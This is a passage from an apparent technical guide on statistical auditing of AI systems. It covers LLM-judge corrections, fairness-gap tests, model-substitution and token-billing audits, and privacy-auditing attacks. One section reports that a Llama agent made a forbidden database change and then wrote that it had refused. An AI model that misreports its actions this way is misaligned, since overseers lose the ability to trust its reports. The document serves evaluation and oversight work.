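Prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier for cheap predictions of risk, can also use a grader's verdicts as the predictions, with hand labels for a random subset of the outputs. This requires no estimate of s or f. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's verdicts by a weight λ:

p̂ = (average human label) + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

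Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give the following numbers for the grader in the example, if the true rate is 1% and the evaluator can grade unlimited outputs automatically:

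| Method | Hand labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 136 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 109 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 58 |

The first two corrections are worse than ignoring the grader. The grader disagrees with the human on 1.09% of outputs, more often than violations occur, so these corrections add more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the verdicts about half weight. A grader that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs would save far more labels, and PPI++ would then need 19.

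Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than hand labels alone. When the violation rate is 1%, a grader that is equally accurate on violations and harmless outputs meets this condition only if it is right more than 99% of the time. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to improve on hand labels, whatever the rate being estimated. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

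*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns the same idea into a sample-size formula. If a study would need n* hand labels without a grader, it needs at least n*(1 − R²) with one, however many outputs the grader scores. R² is the squared correlation between human and grader, about 0.42 in the example. A study that needs 301 labels without a grader would still need at least 174 with one, or about 181 if the grader scores 3,000 outputs. R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, which is hard when violations are rare.

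These figures describe precision, and tests based on them rely on the normal approximation, which fails at low counts. A betting test avoids that approximation. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges' scores to set the probability that a person checks each output, then weights each human label by one over that probability. The false-alarm guarantee is exact no matter when testing stops, even if the judges are badly biased. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, while the best rival method needed 1,100. That interval is far too wide for a 1% limit, and the saving may depend on the setting. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling changes in a system from changes in its judge, cites a proof that choosing uncertain cases adaptively is no better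 than a fixed budget in the long run.

### Counting only confirmed violations

Gao and colleagues give every output some chance of a human check because they want an unbiased estimate. An evaluator who only wants to refute a claim can use a simpler method: check every flagged output by hand and count only the confirmed violations.

If the hand check is sound, a trial counts only when it ends in a violation and the grader flags it, which has probability

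s p ≤ p

If the claim is true, this probability is at most 1%, and the exact binomial test applies with the original limit. The evaluator doesn't need a calibration set. False flags take some of the reviewers' time, and missed violations reduce the test's power, but neither can cause a false alarm.

In the 300-task test, seven confirmed violations refute the claim. If the true rate is 3%, the grader in the example flags about 11 outputs, so reviewers read 11 instead of 300. Power falls from 80% to 70% because only 2.7% of tasks end in a confirmed violation. Running 329 tasks raises power to 79%.

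The loss is much worse with an insensitive grader. If s p is below the limit, the test can't reliably refute the claim however many tasks it uses, so detecting a true rate of 3% requires a grader that catches more than a third of violations. The judge in *Catching One in Five* would not meet this requirement. The evaluator can often make a grader more sensitive by telling it to flag anything doubtful. Suppose it then catches 98% of violations and flags 10% of harmless outputs. Reviewers have to read only about 38 of the 300 outputs in the test, and power is 78%.

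Another option is to also check a random tenth of the unflagged outputs and count each violation found there as ten. The betting test for weighted samples, described in the section on rare failures, remains valid with these weights. The extra checks number about 30 per 300 tasks, but they can reveal a type of violation that the grader never flags.

These results depend on reviewers not confirming harmless outputs. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless outputs that the more sensitive grader flags. An assistant exactly at the limit then appears to have a rate of 1.97%, and the 300-task test gives a false alarm more than a third of the time. With the original grader, which flags fewer harmless outputs, the same reviewers would raise the apparent rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator who makes the grader more sensitive therefore needs more careful reviewers.

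Reviewers may also defer to the grader. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people labelled items on a form that showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards the verdict. Reviewers who see only flagged outputs can guess the verdict even when the form hides it. The evaluator should therefore mix in unflagged outputs and write down what counts as a violation before the review starts.

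### Asking the grader again

Instead of using the human check, one could have the model grade each output, say, ten times and count it as a violation if most attempts flag it. This helps only if the model makes different mistakes on different attempts.

A grader that misreads an output once will probably misread it again, so repeating its judgment adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with 52,500 judgments from seven open models, which decided whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. By the paper's estimate, any number of repeats would give less information than two independent judgments.

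The study also tried to estimate the judges' error rates from the pattern of repeated judgments, without human labels. When the model treated the repeats as independent, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Strongly correlated judgments are nearly unanimous, and the model treated this agreement as evidence of accuracy. The intervals from a beta-binomial model, which allows for the correlation, contained the value in about 90% of settings on the balanced part. But this model did badly when the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which is when an evaluator most needs to know the error rates.

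Using different models helps more, though less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. If the claimed bound is 1%, a panel that unanimously marks even 1% of harmless outputs as harmful can make a compliant assistant appear to break it. It is better to use a panel to choose which outputs people should read.

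### Violations that the transcript hides

Any grader, human or model, that reads only what the assistant wrote will miss some violations. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's change-request task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and wrote that it had refused. A grader who relied on that claim would have scored all 12 runs as safe. Khurdi caught the violations only because he compared databases instead of reading transcripts.

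Khurdi had expected this to be a general habit of AI agents, but the results from the held-out models didn't support that. Apart from one run by DeepSeek V3.2, only the Llama family showed it. It would still remove nearly all the power of a transcript-based test of a Llama agent. Checking flagged cases by hand wouldn't help, because the grader would never flag the affected cases.

A check of the database can also miss violations if it covers too little. The built-in automatic checks in the simulated company software that Khurdi used tested whether the incident had been reopened and whether the change request's status had stayed the same. On the three held-out models, these checks passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs on this task, because the agents had altered other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan. For agents that can change records, the grader therefore has to compare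 the whole database with what the task authorised.

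## How are claims about a difference between groups or models tested?

The tests so far compare one unknown rate with a fixed limit. To test a claim that two groups' selection rates differ by at most five percentage points, the evaluator has to estimate both rates.

### Why a zero gap is the wrong null hypothesis

The hiring tool from the first section selects 40% of group A and 33% of group B. The developer claims that the true gap d is within a tolerance of δ = 0.05, so the null hypothesis is |d| ≤ δ. Most published fairness tests instead use d = 0 as the null hypothesis, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026).

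Rejecting d = 0 shows that the two rates differ, but not that they differ by more than the tolerance. Suppose another tool selects 40% of group A and 36% of group B, a gap of four points where the developer claims at most five. With 5,000 applicants from each group, a test of d = 0 at α = 5% rejects 99% of the time, although the developer's claim is true.

To test the claim itself, the evaluator needs the standard error of the estimated gap. With n applicants from each group, it is

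√([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n)

The evaluator declares a breach when the estimated gap exceeds δ by more than 1.645 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gap has to exceed δ by 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, so the number of applicants needed from each group is

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (d − δ)²

| Selection rates | True gap | Total applicants to show a gap above five points | Total applicants to show a gap above zero |
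|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 34% | 6 points | 57,400 | 1,600 |
| 40% and 33% | 7 points | 14,300 | 1,160 |
| 40% and 30% | 10 points | 2,230 | 560 |
| 40% and 25% | 15 points | 530 | 240 |

The number of trials needed depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so showing that a seven-point gap exceeds a five-point tolerance takes as many trials as showing that a two-point gap exceeds zero.

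Testing a difference takes more applicants when both groups' rates are unknown. If the evaluator knew that the tool selects exactly 33% of group B, they would only need to show that the rate for group A exceeds 38%, which takes about 3,660 applicants. Estimating group B's rate as well roughly doubles the variance of the estimated difference, so the evaluator needs about twice as many applicants from group A and an equal number from group B, nearly four times as many in total.

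The evaluator should also draw equal numbers from the two groups. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and the evaluator samples all applicants at random, the required sample rises from 14,300 to about 38,300, because the estimate for group B is based on so few people.

Comparing two models can take fewer runs, because both can attempt the same tasks. Suppose a developer claims that a new version fails at most five points more often than the old one, but the new version actually fails on 40% of tasks and the old one on 33%. If both fail on the same 30% of tasks, they disagree on 13%. The bracket in the formula then becomes the share of disagreements minus d², or 0.125. The evaluator needs about 1,930 tasks, and running each on both versions takes 3,870 runs instead of 14,300.

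### Betting on the gap

These formulas use the normal approximation and a fixed sample. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, introduced a betting test that needs neither, adapting an earlier test by Shekhar and Ramdas for comparing two samples. In each round, the evaluator draws one applicant from each group. Y_A and Y_B are 1 if the tool selects that applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator plays two games, which multiply the money staked in them by

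1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − δ) and 1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A − δ)

The first game pays off if the tool favours group A by more than δ, and the second if it favours group B by more than δ. The expected factor in the first game is 1 + λ(d − δ), which is at most 1 if the claim holds and λ is not negative. The evaluator puts 50 cents into each game and declares a breach when either reaches $20.

The range that Chugg and colleagues give for λ in this version includes negative values. A negative λ is a bet that the gap is *smaller* than δ, so it would make money on a compliant tool and break the guarantee. An evaluator should keep λ between 0 and 1/(1 + δ).

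Within that range, Chugg and colleagues set the stake with the online Newton step, an algorithm that starts the stake at zero and, after each round, moves it towards values that would have earned more on the outcomes so far. For the hiring tool, the best fixed stake is about 0.043. At that stake, the money in the first game rises by 4.1% when the tool selects only the applicant from group A, falls by 4.5% when it selects only the one from group B, and falls by 0.2% when it makes the same decision for both.

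At that stake, the test takes about 8,500 pairs on average, compared with 7,130 for the fixed test with 80% power. An evaluator who names the favoured group in advance can play a single game with the whole dollar, which takes about 6,900 pairs. Learning the stake from the data takes more pairs.

The method also works on data collected for another purpose, provided the evaluator knows how likely each person was to enter the sample. Each outcome gets the kind of weight described in the section on rare failures, and a further factor keeps the payoff from going negative. The sampling policy may change over time, as in that section, and may also differ between groups. Weighting makes the test longer, and the upper bound that Chugg and colleagues prove on its average length grows with the square of the largest weight.

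As with a single rate, the guarantee still holds if the model is retrained during the audit, provided the claim is that the gap stays within δ at all times. A gap that opens only after the 1,000th round is detected about 1,000 rounds later than one present from the start. If it closes again soon afterwards, the test may miss it.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and health-insurance data, with models whose gaps were about three points on the credit data and six on the insurance data. They compared it with a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction sometimes found the gap sooner than betting did, but with a very high false-alarm rate. With a correction for repeated testing, it was nearly always slower than betting. On the insurance data,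 betting was faster even when its samples were skewed by region and the permutation test's were uniform. These experiments tested whether the gap was zero, so they are better evidence that the method is valid and flexible than of how long a test with a five-point tolerance would take.

### What richer access adds

Pitsiorlas and colleagues test a five-point tolerance with a generalised likelihood ratio. After each decision, their program finds the pair of selection rates more than five points apart that makes the data most probable. It then does the same for pairs within five points of each other. The test statistic is the logarithm of the data's probability under the first pair divided by its probability under the second. The program declares a breach when the statistic reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56. These are the logarithms of 16 and 0.21, the thresholds in the earlier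 example of Wald's test.

Wald's test fixes both error rates in advance, but this program sets them after the outcomes are known. Pitsiorlas and colleagues call their thresholds operational and claim no exact guarantee for either rate.

The problem is worst at the start of an audit. Suppose a tool selects half of each group, and each applicant is equally likely to come from either. If three of the first five applicants come from one group and are all selected, and the other two come from the other group and are both rejected, the statistic is 3.1 and the program declares a breach. The chance of this happening, in either direction, is 3.9%, which is already most of the intended 5%.

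In their experiments, small neural networks predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, and the audits compared results for men and women. The data came from the American Community Survey (ACS) and Adult, a common fairness benchmark. Each audit used up to 4,000 records, drawn without replacement, and the researchers ran each audit 20 times. The table gives results for one network on each dataset. Equal opportunity compares selection rates only among people who actually earn more than $50,000.

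| Dataset and measure | True gap | Audits that declared a breach from decisions alone | Average records, decisions only | Average records, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, selection rates | 9.2 points | 75% | 2,349 | 708 |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 100% | 191 | 77 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 20% | 2,751 | 2,512 |

All the other audits in this table that used only decisions were inconclusive. A fixed test got the equal-opportunity case right every time, but it checked all 3,362 records in the pool, the same records the researchers used to define the true gap. A different network was wrongly judged in breach in two of the 20 audits, though its equal-opportunity gap on the ACS data was only 0.9 points.

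As the last column shows, the ACS audit is less than a third as long when it uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. But it then tests a different quantity, the gap between the groups' average logits, against a separate tolerance. This weakens the argument for giving auditors more access. Audits that use scores, the probabilities themselves, have the same problem. Suppose a tool selects everyone who scores above 0.5. Half of group A scores 0.55 and half 0.45, while 80% of group B scores 0.52 and 20% scores 0.42. Both groups average 0.5, yet their selection rates differ by 30 points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat these audits as proxies, not as exact tests of the claim about decisions.

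Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps when the target stays the same. They trained neural networks to estimate the gap in average predictions of 1,650 small classifiers from 4 to 100 queries. For networks of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the evaluator needs.

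Access beyond the classifier's decisions helps more when the developer may be faking them. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. Their detector did no better than guessing when given only the decisions, however many queries it had. It improved when it was also given the logit and the classifier's internal activations. An auditor who sees only decisions therefore has to trust that they are the ones the tool gives real applicants.

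### Choosing the most informative inputs

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing inputs during the audit. They measure the gap in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Their program, BAFA, trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest AUC gap that fits those scores and one with the smallest. These two gaps form an interval, which BAFA narrows by querying the inputs on which the two models disagree most.

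The first target was a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, giving it an AUC gap of about 0.14. BAFA took 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while sampling evenly across groups took 5,956, a very uncertain figure with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. An error below 0.05, which would be enough to tell a gap of 0.14 from a tolerance of 0.05, took 80 queries with BAFA and 452 with even sampling. The second target was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Its gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. To bring the error below 0.02, BAFA needed 340 queries and even sampling needed 1,748.

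An auditor can't use BAFA's interval to refute a claim at a stated false-alarm rate. The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time in the hate-speech study, where the target and the small models were all versions of BERT, an older language model. It did so less often with GPT-4.1-mini, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the interval as a coverage guarantee when the target and small models differ in this way. They suggest declaring a breach only if the whole interval lies above the limit, but this rule is only as reliable as the interval.

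BAFA always queries the inputs with the most disagreement, so the other inputs have no chance of being selected and weights can't correct the sample. An evaluator who wants a guarantee could use BAFA to decide whether a full audit is worthwhile, then run a betting test on fresh data. To test an AUC gap, each round would need a positive and a negative example from each group, and a group's Y would be 1 if the model ranks its pair correctly.

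### Has the model's behaviour changed?

A regulator who has approved one version of a model may want to know whether the version now in use still behaves the same way. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare the two versions using a program that scores each response from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most ε. The evaluator needs the scoring program and ordinary query access to both versions.

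The test sends each prompt to both versions. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier results, looks for a pattern that separates the old scores b from the new scores b′. The evidence is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If the claim holds, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε ≤ e^ε, the expected factor is at most 1 and the usual threshold of 20 applies.

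Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small chat models, saving ten versions of each along the way. With no tolerance for differences and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama 3 version closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

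The test then used a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. Five versions of Llama 3 trained on unrelated tasks had become more toxic, and the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell at larger tolerances, as it should. For one version, the test raised a false alarm in three of 24 runs at two of the tolerances. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would occur 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

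A distance of 0.0038 would mean little in a contract, because it depends on which networks the test permits. The test also detects improvements, and in another experiment it needed about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translates much better. If the developer claims that the violation rate has risen by at most one percentage point, the payoff from Chugg and colleagues tests that claim directly, in one direction and in percentage points. Neither test is likely to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only rare inputs trigger, unless the evaluator's prompts include those inputs.

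### Is the interface serving the advertised model?

Many companies sell access to the same model through an API, and a provider can save money by serving a compressed copy or a cheaper model instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test for this substitution by comparing two samples of text, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their test checks whether responses to the same prompt are more alike within each sample than between the two. It measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same character or token. To get a p-value, they repeat the comparison with pairs of samples drawn only from the trusted copy.

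With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker against a mild form of compression that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where each endpoint is one provider's version of one model. Each audit cost less than $1. If none of the 31 had differed from the original models, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two flags, so most of the 11 probably differed. Accusing a particular provider requires either correcting for the 31 tests or collecting new samples, for the same reason as with the best of 50 attacks.

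The null hypothesis here is exact equality, which has the same problem as a zero gap. An honest provider's hardware and software can shift the distribution slightly, and a test with a large enough sample will detect the shift. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) widens the null hypothesis to include the legitimate ways of serving a model. Its audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and still detected providers that substituted another model in 10% of cases.

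Other tests need fewer queries but require different kinds of access. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's outputs, describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks the API's response among many responses from a local copy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitors the probabilities that some APIs report for each token.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Access needed | Queries to the API |
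|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The API and the trusted copy have the same distribution of responses | Text from both | About 250 |
| Rank-based test in *DiFR* | The same, for each prompt | Text from the API; token probabilities from a local copy | One per prompt, with about 100 local responses |
| Mei and colleagues | The API serves the stated model in a legitimate way | Responses from the API; local scoring | A few hundred |
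| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | The endpoint has not changed | Token probabilities from the API | One an hour, comparing two windows of 24 |

Tracking probabilities costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for monitoring with the test from Gao and colleagues. This tracking found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The program reports a change when its statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold is a rule of thumb with no stated false-alarm rate, so the changes are only suspected. Two of the providers declined to give details.

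*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's parameters have not changed, using only queries and answers. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the provider changed the model, but the new version may be just as safe as the old one. An evaluator who approved the old version's violation rate would still have to test the new version.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers of commercial models, using the official API as the trusted source. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on two benchmarks. According to the paper, finding no difference does not prove that a reseller is serving the official model, because the result covers only the prompts and sample size used.

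### Does the provider bill for the right number of tokens?

Providers usually charge by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might generate "Morocco" as one token, and the provider could bill for three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the provider reports the tokens the model generated.

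The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which are available for open models but require the provider's cooperation for closed ones. For each response, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. If E is the reported number minus this estimate, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + λE

An honest provider sometimes reports more tokens than the average and sometimes fewer, so E averages zero and the expected factor is 1. To allow an average overcount of up to half a token per response, the auditor could subtract 0.5 from E.

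With Llama 3.2 1B, Velasco and colleagues used a stake of λ = 0.07. If a provider adds one token per response on average, the evidence typically can't grow by more than 7% per response, so it takes at least 44 responses on average to reach 20. In their simulations, the test detected dishonest providers in fewer than about 70 responses. They also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each of three models, with up to 100 responses per audit, and the test raised no false alarms.

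The guarantee requires that 1 + λE never goes below zero for an honest provider. Velasco and colleagues set λ to 90% of the largest value that kept 1 + λE positive for all of 400 honest responses. A later response with an unusually low count could still make 1 + λE negative, although they saw no such case. They also assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could bill the auditor honestly and overcharge everyone else.

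## How have claimed privacy guarantees been refuted?

A test of differential privacy also compares two rates, but the claim limits their ratio rather than their difference. Developers who train models on medical records or private messages use differential privacy to promise that nobody can learn much about one person from the finished model. The promise is numerical and backed by a mathematical proof, but the proof or the code can contain a mistake, which auditors look for by attacking the trained models.

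### What the guarantee limits

To limit the effect of any one record, a differentially private training program adds random noise, so two runs on the same data give different models. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one more record, and S any set of models that the program M might produce. The program satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

for every choice of D, D′ and S, and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here ε is the privacy loss from the first section, and δ is a small allowance, often 10⁻⁵, for rare outputs that reveal more.

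A membership inference attack examines a finished model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attack answers "yes". The left side of the inequality is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of models trained with the record that it flags. The probability on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of models trained without the record that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives

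(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so an attack that wrongly flags 1% of the models trained without the record can flag at most about 1.23% of those trained with it. If the true ratio of these two rates is higher for even one attack on one record, the claim is false.

### A claim of 0.21 tested on 200,000 models

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the public code for backpropagation clipping, a method of training neural networks privately. The method's developers claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that was 98.9% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

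The auditors gave one extra image the wrong label, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their attack used each model's loss on this image, a measure of how poorly the model's prediction fits the wrong label. Training on the image tends to lower this loss, so the attack flagged every model with a loss below 2.64 as having trained on it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
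| 100,000 models trained with the image | 4,922 | 95,078 |
| 100,000 models trained without it | 174 | 99,826 |

The observed ratio is about 28, which would correspond to an ε of 3.34. But an observed ratio can be misleading. An attack that flags one model trained with the image and none trained without it has an infinite ratio, and a few more runs could bring that down to 1. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used Clopper–Pearson bounds, with a joint error probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The true-positive rate is almost certainly above 4.491% and the false-positive rate below 0.274%, so

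ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

This is more than 13 times the claimed value. With the usual error probability of 5%, the same counts give a lower bound of about 3.17.

The attack missed 95% of the models trained on the image, and only 52.4% of its answers were right. The claimed ε = 0.21 allows an accuracy of up to 55.2%, so the attack's accuracy alone would not have refuted the claim. The evidence against it came from the few models the attack flagged as trained on the image, 97% of which had been trained on it.

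Tramèr and colleagues note that training 1,000 models, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. With 500 models of each kind, the attack would typically produce about 25 true positives and one false positive. The lower bound on the true-positive rate would then be about 2.8% and the upper bound on the false-positive rate about 1.5%. Their ratio is 1.9, above the maximum of 1.23 that the claim allows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 600 models in total would give 80% power. The auditors trained more than 1,000 models to show that ε was at least ten times the claimed value and to get a better-looking graph.

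A betting test would need fewer models. The auditor trains them in pairs, one with the image and one without, and multiplies the evidence after each pair by

1 + λ(Y₁ − e^ε Y₀ − δ)

where Y₁ is 1 if the attack flags the model trained with the image, and Y₀ is 1 if it flags the other. If the claim holds, the expected factor is at most 1. With λ = 0.75, a true positive multiplies the evidence by 1.75 and a false positive cuts it to about 7% of its value. Six true positives and no false positives are enough to reach the threshold of 20. With the rates in the table, the test takes about 145 pairs on average, or 290 models.

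### Choosing the attack and finding the bug

Tramèr and colleagues chose the image from the first 25 in the MNIST test set. They trained 1,000 models with each image and another 1,000 with none of them, then kept the image that gave the largest lower bound on ε. They also added a checkerboard pattern to one corner to make it more distinctive. They used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold of 2.64. They had no theory showing that this was the best attack, but a poor choice could not raise the false-alarm rate, because they discarded all these models before the main test.

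After the audit showed that something was wrong, the auditors found the cause in the code. Private training limits how much any one example can change the model, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code averaged the loss over batches of 4,096 images, which divided each image's influence by 4,096. It applied the limit after this division but calculated the noise as though the limit came first, so the noise was 4,096 times too small.

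The developers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy code, one of which its authors had fixed before publication.

### Why this claim is easier to test than a failure rate

An evaluator testing the assistant's 1% limit needs tasks that represent ordinary use. The privacy claim covers every dataset and record, so the auditors could choose the image most likely to expose a leak, without showing that anyone's real data resembled it. They also didn't need a grader, because they chose which models to train with the image. Each training run used fresh noise, so the runs were independent trials.

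The claim is also precise enough to test. An auditor can choose one attack on one record and measure the two probabilities that the claim limits, without having to check every possible set of models, which would be impossible. A promise that a model "does not memorise personal data" can't be tested this way because it doesn't limit either probability.

The auditor needs to run the developer's training program many times on chosen data, and larger values of ε require more runs. To refute a claim of ε = 8, the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate has to exceed e^8, or about 2,981. Even if the attack never made a mistake, the auditor would need about 11,000 models trained without the record to get a low enough upper bound on the false-positive rate. Training that many models is feasible for a small digit classifier but not for a large language model.

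### Testing many records in one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, tested many records in one training run instead of training the model many times. The auditor prepares m test records, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores how strongly the model seems to reflect each canary, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

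If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The auditor counts the correct guesses and applies the exact binomial test with this probability as the limit. For a claimed ε of about 1.1, at most 75% of guesses should be right on average, so 83 correct guesses out of 100 refute the claim at the 5% level. The table shows the fewest guesses that could refute each claim if all of them were right.

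| Claimed ε | Largest expected share of correct guesses | Fewest guesses that could refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 55.2% | 6 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 24 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8,932 |

The guesses depend on one another because all the canaries affect the same model. Including one canary can change another's score, and the noise in a single run can affect many guesses. Earlier researchers had tested several records per run as a shortcut, but without proving that the result was valid.

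Steinke and colleagues proved it by holding the finished model fixed and considering the coins one at a time. Before training, each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Under differential privacy, whatever the earlier coins showed, this model was at most e^ε times as probable with one result of the next coin as with the other. By Bayes' rule, the guess about that coin is then right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The betting tests in the section on dependent trials required this same condition, and it also ensures that the binomial test keeps its false-alarm rate here.

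A positive δ weakens the test because it allows the program to expose some records completely with a small probability. This increases the false-alarm rate by at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, that limit is 10%, twice the usual α. The exact increase is normally much smaller, and Steinke and colleagues give a formula for it.

One privacy audit tested an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor could see the model after every training step and insert artificial gradients, the values used to adjust the model during training.

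| ε according to the proof | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

None of these bounds contradicts the proof, but they show how large a breach must be for the audit to detect it. If a program's true ε were 8, a similar audit could refute a claim that ε is 3, but not a claim that it is 4. The true confidence is slightly below the nominal 95%, because the researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy at ε = 8 only from 78% to 76%.

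An auditor who can insert only ordinary images and see only the final model gets weaker results. In that setting, adding more canaries eventually made the bound worse, probably because the model could not memorise them all.

### Getting a tighter bound from the same guesses

Some of the gap between the lower bound and the true ε comes from the analysis. Steinke and colleagues simulated a program that adds normally distributed noise to each coin's result, with a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 coins, their best result was 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, but the lower bound on ε was 2.675. This happens because the test must be valid for every program that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, including contrived ones whose leaks occur together in a few runs.

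*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by testing a more detailed claim. It uses f-differential privacy, which replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve, f, that gives the lowest false-negative rate any attack may achieve at each false-positive rate. For normally distributed noise, the curve depends on one number, μ. An attacker's task is then as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1.

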